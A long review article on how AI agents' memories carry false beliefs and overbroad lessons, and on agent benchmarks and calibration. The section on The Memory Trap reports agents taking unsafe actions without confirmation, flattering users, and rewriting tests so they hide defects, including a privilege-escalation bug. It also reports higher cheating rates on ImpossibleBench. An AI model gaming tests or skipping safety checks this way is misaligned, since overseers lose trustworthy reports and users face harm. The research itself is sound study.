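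In its seventh hour, Agent 1 noticed that its file gave the simulation's speed as 600 steps per second, deliberately measured it again and got 62. It then decided to repeat other measurements it had marked as verified, and corrected its figure for the height of a jump. In the formula, this habit keeps p from falling to nearly zero. Rechecking carries little risk on the island, where nothing breaks permanently, but in a live system, retrying an action that once failed can cost money or do damage.

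Cloos and colleagues also suggest letting agents share their notes. The false beliefs differed from agent to agent, so other agents' notes would contradict most of them. For example, twelve agents could have told agent 12 that jumping works. Sharing notes would help less with a mistake that every copy of a model tends to make.

Even when contrary evidence arrives, it doesn't always correct a false belief. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines an episode in which a small fine-tuned model rewrote its memory after every step. At one point, the memory placed the agent in the bathroom and listed a metal pot as holding an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but repeated the claim about the pot over several updates, while the observations continued to show an empty pot. Here p was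 high and q was low. The researchers chose this episode after the fact, so it shows that such errors occur but not that they are frequent, and larger models may make fewer of them.

### Belief Memory: keeping the alternatives

Liao and colleagues argue that false beliefs begin to persist when an agent stores a single conclusion. After a few timeouts, their Belief Memory system might instead store both "API X is down" and "API X is limiting requests", each with a score. When the agent later looks up the API, it sees both explanations and may try again.

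A new explanation starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports it, the system raises its score p according to the strength of the evidence, Δ, which is a number from 0 to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\big)$$

If p and Δ are both 0.7, the new score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. An upper limit on the score keeps the system from treating any explanation as certain. When an observation supports a competing explanation, the old one's score drops to 0.25. Liao and colleagues call the scores probabilities, but the scores of competing explanations don't have to add up to 1. A language model estimates the strength of the evidence, and they acknowledge that the results are not calibrated.

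With half of the available stored experience, the system completed 59.9% of ALFWorld tasks using an open Qwen3 model. The best of the other memory systems completed 54.0%, and the model without memory completed 22.4%. With all of the stored experience, the system averaged 58.7%, and it did slightly worse than the best competitor in unfamiliar rooms (53.8% against 54.5%).

When Liao and colleagues hid the uncertainty scores from the agent during retrieval, its success rate fell from 59.9% to 51.8%, which is the best sign that the agent used them. Replacing the belief-based memory with single conclusions lowered success to 28.7%. But that version is a poor stand-in for ordinary memory, because Mem0, which also stores single conclusions, reached 39.8% in the same comparison.

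In another experiment, the researchers planted wrong conclusions in the memory and then updated it with a mixture of valid and misleading observations. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as large a share of the errors as a memory of single conclusions, and needed 4.75 steps on average. It seems to respond better to the evidence it receives, but Agent 12's problem was that it had stopped collecting evidence.

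The update rule has two weaknesses. First, it treats every observation as independent evidence. Three timeouts within a minute probably have the same cause, but with Δ at 0.7 they would raise the score for "API X is down" from 0.7 to 0.91 and then to 0.97. Second, the fixed drop to 0.25 can make beliefs swing back and forth. After one successful call, "API X is down" has a score of 0.25. Another timeout raises it to 1 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.775 and lowers "API X works" to 0.25. The explanation that fits the latest observation then has the higher score, which is close to the behaviour that Liao and colleagues criticise in other memories.

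The remedy also depends on the model thinking of an alternative and admitting doubt when it writes the note. Agent 12 was instructed to mark its uncertainty and chose the label "verified", so it would probably also have given a high score to its claim about jumping. An agent might not try jumping even if its notes showed a 10% chance that it works. It also needs a reason to explore, such as the bonus for rarely tried options in Anti-Persistence.

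One other feature of Belief Memory may help with notes like agent 12's. An entry's priority in retrieval falls with the time since its last update:

$$\text{priority} = \text{relevance} \times \lambda^{\text{time since last update}}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

A note that stops the agent from gathering evidence gets no updates, so it slowly loses its place in the context. Correct notes that the agent hasn't used for a while lose their place at the same rate.

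### True notes applied too widely

Scores don't help if a note is accurate but the agent applies it where it doesn't belong, as agent 1 did with its throwing technique. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this problem where the mistake could do serious harm. In their experiments, an agent learned an appropriate lesson from a harmless task, then faced a different task in a new session.

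In one series, the agent did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. One agent's note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)." The user was referring to a trivial clean-up, but the note covers every action.

Liang and colleagues separate errors of writing from errors of reading. Let H be the original interaction and m the memory of it, and let sc stand for scope, the set of situations to which each one applies. If the agent wrongly applies the memory in a situation x outside sc(H), then either

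$$x \in \mathrm{sc}(m) \quad \text{(the note is too broad)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \notin \mathrm{sc}(m) \quad \text{(the agent stretches the note)}$$

A transcript has the same scope as the interaction it records, so any error it causes is an error of reading.

Each model wrote notes in 120 such sessions, then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, including payments, where it would have found a reason to stop if it had looked. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in less than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet took it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. With the raw transcript instead of a note, their rates ranged from 10% to 60%.

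The notes did harm even when the agent could have run the safety check itself, without asking the user. They did about as much harm in everyday tasks as in coding, although the notes all came from coding chores.

A model judged that 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. But the notes with the broadest wording did not consistently cause the most unsafe actions, so a developer can't reliably find the dangerous notes by reading them. Better notes wouldn't solve the whole problem, because in tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of cases whether it had a note or a transcript.

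Notes about a user's feelings had similar effects. After a user asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred that user's poem to a better one in 55% of cases, up from 21%. After a user complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory.

In another series, the agent maintained software whose code was correct but whose tests were out of date, so the right fix was to update the tests. After ten such sessions, the agent received 50 cases in which the tests were right and the code was broken. It could not edit the code, so it should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. In 82.3% of episodes with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect. The rate was 3.2% without memory and 0.8% with raw transcripts.

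One of the defects gave users with an unknown role the rights of an administrator. Across five models, agents with notes hid it in 33 of 60 episodes, while agents without memory hid it in none of 15. In 30 of the 33, the rewritten test required the faulty behaviour, so a later correction of the code would make the test fail. Such a note could also become self-confirming, because all the tests pass after the edit and an agent that learns from test results would count this as another success for its procedure. Liang and colleagues did not follow the agents long enough to see whether that happens.

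These percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong, because the researchers designed the safety scenarios to reveal the problem and the harness loaded the memory into every new session, whether or not it was relevant. Nearly all the models came from Anthropic, and their results differed considerably. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from the test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

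### Testing a memory with counterfactual questions

Deletion tests and the experiments on scope both measure a bad memory by the failures it causes. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, look for signs of a bad memory before the agent answers. They call a memory false if the lesson it suggests earns a much lower reward on a new task than on the tasks it came from. This can happen when the lesson rests on a coincidence, the environment has changed, or newer knowledge contradicts the lesson. Their definition covers true notes applied too widely as well as claims that were wrong from the start.

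Suppose an assistant has mostly had academic conversations with a user and has learned that "X" is a mathematical symbol. In the test, this memory stays fixed while the assistant answers a counterfactual question, in this case what "X" would mean in a conversation about social media. Cloos and colleagues instead kept the goal fixed and changed the memory.

The method compares the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes just before answering. If the memory M consists of N solved questions q₁ to q_N, and q′ is the counterfactual question, the shift is

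$$\Delta(q') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(M_{-i}, q') - h(M_{-i}, q_i)\big]$$

where h is the hidden state and M₋ᵢ is the memory without its i-th example. The researchers measure how far this shift points from one possible answer towards the other. When the answer ought to change, as with "X", too small a shift indicates a false memory. When the lesson ought to hold, as basic driving skills should in a new country, too large a shift does.

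The method separated false from sound memories with an AUROC of 76.2% to 96.7%, depending on the cause. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false memory gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50%. On mathematics, programming and general reasoning benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by 3.4 to 23.3 points. Tran and colleagues also found that monitoring only the agent's answers often missed false memories.

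The paper describes the hidden states as showing the agent's beliefs, but its derivation supports a weaker claim. Under the paper's assumptions, the shift towards an answer equals the change in the model's preference for that answer. The test can therefore detect a preference that is still too weak to change the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model believes one thing and says another.

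The test would be hard to use on an agent like Eko. It needs access to hidden states, which companies don't normally provide for commercial models. It also works on sets of solved questions, whereas Eko's memory is a file of mixed facts, routes and advice. Above all, someone has to choose the counterfactual question and decide in advance whether the answer should change. A developer would have to suspect that jumping works before testing agent 12's note this way.

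## Unfamiliar games: repeated failure over long runs

Unlike Eko's agents, which had no task, an agent in an unfamiliar game has a goal but isn't told the rules, so it must infer them from the results of its actions. It can carry a lesson into a later attempt only if it learns one from the current failure, but agents often repeat a move that can't work even after reading that it failed. Most of the evidence on this comes from failures within one run, when the earlier moves may still be in the context, rather than from separate episodes.

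### Four environments with hidden rules

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSEYARENA*, built four environments whose rules stay fixed during a task but change from task to task.

| Environment | What the agent does | What it has to discover | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights | Toggles one bulb at a time until all are on | Which other bulbs must be on or off before a bulb responds | 200 steps |
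| AI Trading | Buys and sells shares | How each day's news affects each price | 120 days |
| Energy Dispatch | Sets the output of thermal, wind, solar and battery power | Cycles of 15 to 25 days in the efficiency of wind and solar power | 120 days |
| Repo System | Installs software packages until a Python project runs | Which versions work together | 120 commands |

Each environment has 30 tasks. Every model attempted each task four times, and nothing carried over between attempts, so the benchmark measures learning within an episode.

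Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best overall of the 15 or so models tested. The table compares its average success rate, or its average profit in AI Trading, with human players' results. The last column shows the model's results when the prompt stated the hidden rules.

| Environment | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | The same model, told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights | 81.7% | 44.2% | 100% |
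| AI Trading (profit) | 92.6% | 67.7% | 135.5% |
| Energy Dispatch | 25.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| Repo System | 77.5% | 65.8% | 96.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models apply rules well but struggle to discover them. Three of the four environments support this. Energy Dispatch doesn't, because the model did slightly better than the average person without the rules, and giving it the rules didn't raise its score. It scored lower with them by about four tasks, which could be chance. Energy Dispatch may also be hard even for an agent that knows the cycles, because it has to balance demand, budget, carbon emissions and stability for 120 days.

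AI Trading offers the clearest sign that an agent can have the evidence it needs and still fail to use it. A short program that fitted a linear regression to all past prices and news each day made a profit of 197%, close to the 211% made by a trader who knew every future price. A version that used only the latest 15 days did equally well. The language models could see the latest 50 days, so their limited history doesn't explain their lower profits. However, they had to estimate the relationships without running code.

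### Why 47 attempts failed

Xu and colleagues read 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and sorted the problems into four kinds. One attempt could have several.

| Problem | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Too little exploration | 38 (81%) |
| Failure to use information it had already gathered | 27 (57%) |
| Repeating invalid actions despite negative feedback | 13 (28%) |
| Inability to plan | 2 (4%) |

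An agent explores too little when it settles on an explanation that fits what it has seen and never tests it further. Suppose bulb 3 responds only when bulb 2 is on and bulb 1 is off. The agent turns on bulb 2, then bulb 3, and concludes that bulb 3 needs only bulb 2. Nothing contradicts this because bulb 1 happens to be off. Later, with bulb 1 on, bulb 3 stops responding, which the agent's rule doesn't account for. A single test with bulb 1 on would have revealed the missing condition. An unlucky result could similarly mislead an agent in the button-pressing experiments, but here every result is reliable, and the agent goes wrong because it tests too few combinations.

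The harness may have caused some of the memory problems. To save space, it kept past actions and their results in the context but removed the model's earlier reasoning. The agent could see that it had toggled bulb 3 at step 40 but not which hypothesis it had been testing.

A separate experiment on Repo System varied how many past turns the model could see. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 65.8% of the tasks with 200 turns, 70.0% with 150, 76.7% with 100 and 70.8% with 50. The open model gpt-oss-120b also did best with 100. Xu and colleagues infer that agents can't reason well over very long histories. That inference is doubtful if each turn is one command, because an attempt ends after 120 commands. The windows of 150 and 200 turns would then hold the same text, so the four-point difference between them would be noise. A window of 100 turns would differ from the full record only during the last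 20 commands, too late to explain an 11-point improvement over the 200-turn score.

A worked example didn't help either. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 65.8% of the tasks without one and 66.7% when its prompt included the 12 commands that had solved another Repo System task. The hidden rules differ between tasks, so the example could at most have taught the model how to investigate. This is a small test of transfer between tasks, though the example came from the researchers rather than from one of the agent's own earlier episodes.

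### A loop, action by action

A puzzle with three bulbs shows how an agent can get stuck. Bulb A always responds, bulb B responds only while A is on, and bulb C responds only while A is on and B is off. Xu and colleagues used these rules in their instructions for human players, but the sequence below is invented.

| Step | Toggle | Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Works | on | off | off |
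| 2 | B | Works | on | on | off |
| 3 | C | No response | on | on | off |
| 4 | C | No response | on | on | off |
| 5 | C | No response | on | on | off |
| 6 | C | No response | on | on | off |
| 7 | B | Works | on | off | off |
| 8 | C | Works | on | off | on |
| 9 | B | Works | on | on | on |

After step 2, two of the three bulbs are on, and only C looks left to do. But the agent has to turn B off again, which looks like a step backwards. After step 3, the agent learns only that C remains inactive and that the other bulbs must be in a specific state. That is enough to rule out the next three actions, since the other bulbs haven't changed and C will fail for the same reason. Trying again could make sense if faults were random, as with a service that sometimes times out, but here the agent learns nothing from a repeat.

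Xu and colleagues measure such behaviour with a loop ratio:

$$\text{loop ratio} = \frac{\text{actions spent immediately repeating a fruitless action in the same state}}{\text{all actions}}$$

Steps 4 to 6 are repeats, so counting only repeats gives a ratio of 3/9, or 33%. The measure misses longer cycles. If the agent kept turning B off and on, the state would change each time and none of these actions would count, although the agent would be just as stuck.

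Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer tasks. The loops waste steps, but they may also be a sign that the model has no idea how the bulbs work and so has little reason to choose one action over another. Some of the weaker models did no better than an agent that picked its actions at random, and sometimes did worse. Unlike a looping model, a random agent doesn't repeat one failed action for long. Longer attempts didn't solve the problem, since most models' success rates levelled off well before the step limit.

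One possible cause is the copying that Kwon and colleagues measured. Each time the agent repeats a failed action, another copy enters its history, which could make the next repeat even more likely. Xu and colleagues did not test this.

Agents also repeat failures that happened before the current task began. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, gave agents in simulated homes a record of earlier activity and then a new task. In one kind of task, the record shows that an attempt to open the top drawer failed because it was locked, and the agent should later use the bottom drawer instead. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, had an average success rate of 64.2% across four kinds of task. Of 400 sampled failures, 61.3% began when the agent acted on a belief that the record contradicted, such as an object's old location. This is closer to learning across episodes than OdysseyArena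 is, but the agent reads about failures that were not its own. The designers also built every task to require memory, so the 61.3% figure is weak evidence of how often memory is the problem elsewhere.

### Pokémon: one game, many contexts

A game of Pokémon takes far too many moves to fit in a model's context. The harness repeatedly clears the agent's context during a single game, so text has to carry its progress forward, much as it does between episodes.

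Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini Plays Pokémon, a public run of Pokémon Blue. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints the report's description of the harness. The harness gave Gemini a screenshot and some information from the game's memory, and converted its actions into button presses. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the record of those turns with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the existing summaries.

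This schedule limits how often the harness rewrites old information. After 10,000 turns, a fact from the first hundred turns has gone through one summary and ten compressions. If the fact has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, as assumed in the ARC-AGI Stream example, it has about an 80% chance of surviving all 11. If the harness instead rewrote a single summary every 100 turns, the fact would go through 100 rewrites and have about a 13% chance of surviving.

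A summary can also preserve a false claim, for example that a guard will step aside for an item sold in a certain town. The agent rereads the claim every turn and may search the town's shops for hundreds of turns, long after the harness has deleted the moves that led to the mistake. Deleting a false sentence from an Eko agent's notes improved its play, but someone first had to notice that the sentence was false. In the Pokémon harness, a second instance of Gemini had this job. Every 25 turns, it read the player's context, criticised the player's performance and tried to point out hallucinations (made-up statements). It could catch a claim that conflicted with the current screen. But it saw the same context as the player, so it could not check an old summary against moves that the harness had already cleared.

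Keeping more of the original record also caused a problem. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history once the context grew past about 100,000 tokens. Summaries therefore save space and also remove old moves that the model might copy.

The harness also provided a lot of specialised help. Gemini was instructed to explore, and it could call on two more copies of itself with prompts for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. The run shows that the model could sustain a very long game with this harness, but nobody ran the same game without the summaries, so we don't know how much they contributed.

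Models in 2026 need less help. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images of the game. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, says that Claude Fable 5 also beat FireRed using screenshots. Both companies mention these results only briefly, and neither gives a comparison that would isolate the effect of memory.

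Pokémon FireRed is also not really unfamiliar, since it came out in 2004 and a model has probably read many guides to it during training. A better example from OpenAI is Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. The model completed a randomised daily challenge in it, though knowledge of the first Slay the Spire may have helped.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning from one level to the next

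GPT-5.6 Sol had much more trouble with games designed to be unlike anything it had seen. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents 135 such games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation included a game only if at least two members of the public completed it on their first try.

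Every game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements. A player who fails a level can reset and try again. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a reset restarts only the current level and counts as an action.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. Let a be the agent's actions on a level and h the number used by a roughly median human player among those who completed it. The harness study *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's formula for a completed level as

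$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The foundation described a limit for its official tests of five times the number of actions a human took, so a completed level scores at least 1/25, or 4%.

Suppose people need 20 actions for a level. An agent uses 20, fails, resets, and then finishes in 19. It has used 40 actions in total and scores (20/40)² = 25%, even though its second attempt was excellent. In a game with five such levels, an agent that makes this mistake once, on the first level, and then plays as well as people scores

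$$\frac{1 \times 0.25 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5}{15} = 95\%$$

An agent that makes it on every level scores 25%. The benchmark therefore rewards an agent that carries lessons from one level to the next within a run. It measures only the first run at each game, so it doesn't test whether an agent plays better in a second run or learns from one game how to approach another.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The foundation reported a score of 0.50% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the April 2026 version of its paper, on the 55 games it uses to test commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface. It reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management.

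Both harnesses carry information forward during a game. In the Standard harness, the model writes a reply with each action and can include notes for later turns. Astra wrote these notes in a compact shorthand. One recorded that at turn 5 the player was at position (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west. Others listed the coordinates of each control and the remaining steps of a plan.

OpenAI reports that when it examined the official harness in July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and kept only the moves and brief accompanying notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the context could hold only about 40 grids at a time. A discovery from the tutorial level could drop out of the context unless the model kept copying it into its notes.

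The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. When OpenAI tested these two changes on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

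ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately. Its figures for Astra cover six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

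The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is large in every row. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Across the combinations of game and effort setting it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter because it didn't have to work out the game again before every move.

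Each row compares the same weights on the same games, so the harness must account for nearly all of the difference. This is strong evidence that an agent's success over a long run depends on what remains in its context. It also suggests that some failures in OdysseyArena, whose harness removed earlier reasoning too, were due to the harness as well as the model.

However, the Standard harness also has notes and a partial history, so the gap compares two kinds of memory and doesn't measure the benefit of having memory at all. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness puts Astra in an unusual situation. A model trained to rely on written notes might lose less under it. A stateless baseline would have to clear the agent's context at the start of every level.

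The results also don't show which part of the Provider Adapter matters most, because OpenAI gives no separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction. In the bottom row of the table, the gap is still 61.5 points at the lowest setting. If that setting really switches off private reasoning, there is little of it to retain, so compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the history would have to explain most of the gap.

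The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

### Other ways to keep the history

An agent can also store what it learns as software. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the guards' movements. Another program compared predictions with what happened. Such a check could expose a false belief about the rules as soon as a prediction fails, but only if the agent tries an action that tests the belief.

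Better access to the history doesn't always help. A harness from Duke University lets a model search its past actions with Python code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation had let the researchers see only three games while they designed their harnesses, and it concluded that success on familiar games often doesn't carry over to new ones. In this case, the designers had built their own experience into the software, and that experience didn't carry over.

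Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The foundation has shown that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so such claims need independent testing on hidden games. In the foundation's competition, programs must play hidden games offline, on a single graphics processor and within nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 out of 100 under those conditions.

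## The contract experiment: judging difficulty after failures

An agent that has failed a game level several times has to decide whether to try again. The decision depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed, and an agent that can read about its past failures should estimate this better than one that can't. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this on language models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). Some models made better choices after failing, but mostly because they became more cautious. They hardly improved at telling which tasks they could solve.

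### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The model plays a software contractor and receives nine offers in turn, each for a Python task from the benchmark BigCodeBench. It first states how likely it is to solve the task, then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it has one attempt, and it earns $1 if the program is correct and loses $1 if it isn't. All earlier offers, decisions, programs and results stay in the context, so the model can read its past answers and their rewards, as in in-context reinforcement learning. Here, though, it can also decline a task, and then it never finds out whether it could have solved it.

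Barkan and colleagues controlled the difficulty by collecting 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Nine contracts can mix these two kinds in 2⁹ = 512 orders, and the experiment used every order once. Exactly half of the tasks at each position were therefore solvable, so a change between the first contract and the ninth can't come from easier or harder tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received slightly adjusted sequences. The first contract serves as a stateless baseline because the model sees it with no history.

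Let α be the share of solvable tasks that the model accepts and β the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,(-1) = \frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}$$

A model that accepts everything (α = β = 1) earns nothing on average, and neither does one that declines everything or decides by coin toss. A model with perfect judgement accepts all the solvable tasks and no others, which earns $0.50 per offer, or $4.50 over nine contracts.

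### Calibration, discrimination and caution

Profit in this experiment depends on calibration, discrimination and caution. Calibration is how closely a model's predicted chances of success match its results. For example, a well-calibrated model solves about 80% of the tasks for which it predicts an 80% chance of success. Overconfidence, the average predicted success rate minus the actual one, is a coarse measure of miscalibration.

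Discrimination is the ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Barkan and colleagues measure it with the AUROC, which Tran and colleagues also used for false memories. Here the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen solvable task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolvable one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Caution is how high an estimate has to be before the model accepts. Suppose a model gives these estimates for ten contracts:

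| What would happen | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| It would succeed | 95%, 92%, 90%, 86%, 78% |
| It would fail | 91%, 83%, 80%, 75%, 70% |

The average estimate is 84%, so the model is overconfident by 34 points. Of the 25 possible pairs of one solvable and one unsolvable task, the model ranks 20 correctly, so its AUROC is 0.80. If it accepts every task it rates above 50%, it takes all ten and earns nothing. If it accepts only those above 85%, it takes five, solves four and earns $3, or $0.30 per offer. Lowering every estimate by 34 points and keeping the 50% threshold would lead to the same five acceptances. Both changes increase the model's earnings without improving its ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

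Caution increases earnings only if the model can already discriminate somewhat between tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail. A model that always answers "50%" is not overconfident on this set of tasks, but its AUROC is 0.5, and it will earn nothing on average whichever contracts it accepts.

### What the models learned from failing

GPT-4.1 barely changed over the nine contracts. It stayed highly overconfident, accepted nearly as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as its failures accumulated, down to about 50% by the fifth contract, and earned more as a result. But its ability to rank tasks, measured by AUROC, did not improve, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly.

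Among the other models, profits rose substantially for all the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, again with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, despite being larger. Several small models got worse at discrimination as their history grew.

Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract. Barkan and colleagues present this as persistent overconfidence, but some of it is reasonable after so few results. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 80% and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier tasks. If it then solves four tasks out of eight, its estimate should fall to

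$$\frac{8+4}{10+8} = 67\%$$

Eight results are enough to justify a visible change in a model's estimates, but GPT-4.1's hardly moved. Eight may be too few for a model to learn which kinds of task it fails, which would help explain why caution changed more than discrimination, the ability to tell tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail.

Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its confidence. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. If a lost dollar matters L to the agent and a gained dollar matters G, it should accept only when its estimate p satisfies

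$$p\,G > (1-p)\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If gains and losses count equally, the confidence threshold for accepting a contract is 50%. If a loss counts three times as much as a gain, the threshold rises to 75%. When many estimates lie just above a high threshold, a small drop in confidence turns many acceptances into refusals.

A threshold of this kind predicted nearly all of the models' decisions, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decide almost rationally but from estimates that are too high. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same decisions it was supposed to explain, and any low threshold perfectly fits a model that accepts everything. The model also wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, so it may have made the decision agree with the estimate.

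The instructions also encouraged caution. They warned that some contracts were very challenging, told the model to decline any it wasn't confident about, and said that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. The experiment therefore shows that some models can act on this lesson when the prompt states it, but not that they would draw it themselves. A control with false results, like the reversed scores that Kwon and colleagues used, could test how much the models relied on what had actually happened.

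### Confidence during a task

In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' private reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the task before estimating its chance of success. They avoided this problem in another experiment by using longer tasks, which an agent can't finish without acting. The agent attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which involves fixing a reported problem in an existing software project. It could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call it estimated how likely it was to eventually succeed.

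All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned about the task. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models got better during the work at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The models that reasoned privately did no better than the others.

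A newer test found the opposite movement in confidence, but it was hardly more informative. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. One copy of a model did the work, and other copies estimated its chance of success at different times. The table gives the average estimates in per cent. (Those before the work and after a search for bugs are the actual rate plus the reported overconfidence.)

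| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Estimate before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| After a quarter of the steps | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| After half | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| After three quarters | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| On reviewing the finished program | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| On reviewing it with orders to find bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

Confidence fell during the work, then jumped when a reviewer saw the finished program. The reviewer saw only the result, so it missed the false starts that had lowered the confidence of the observer who saw the unfinished work. Claude's average estimate of 17% was too low, but the reviewer's estimate of 61% was more than twice the actual rate.

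The drop in confidence barely predicted failure, because it was about the same size whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in successful attempts, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. After three quarters of the steps, the AUROC was close to guessing for GPT (0.53) and Claude (0.52), but higher for Gemini (0.64). For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks a little better than reviews of the finished program, but with 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

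Asking the reviewer to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for correct programs and 12 for faulty ones, so the instruction made the model more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Sonnet 3.5 changed in much the same way after its failed contracts. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for faulty programs than for correct ones, which would be an improvement in judgement, but those differences could be due to chance.

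*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting command-line tasks. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, which measures its ability much better than a single run. GLM-5.2, a strong open model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. On one task, both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, or 81%, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

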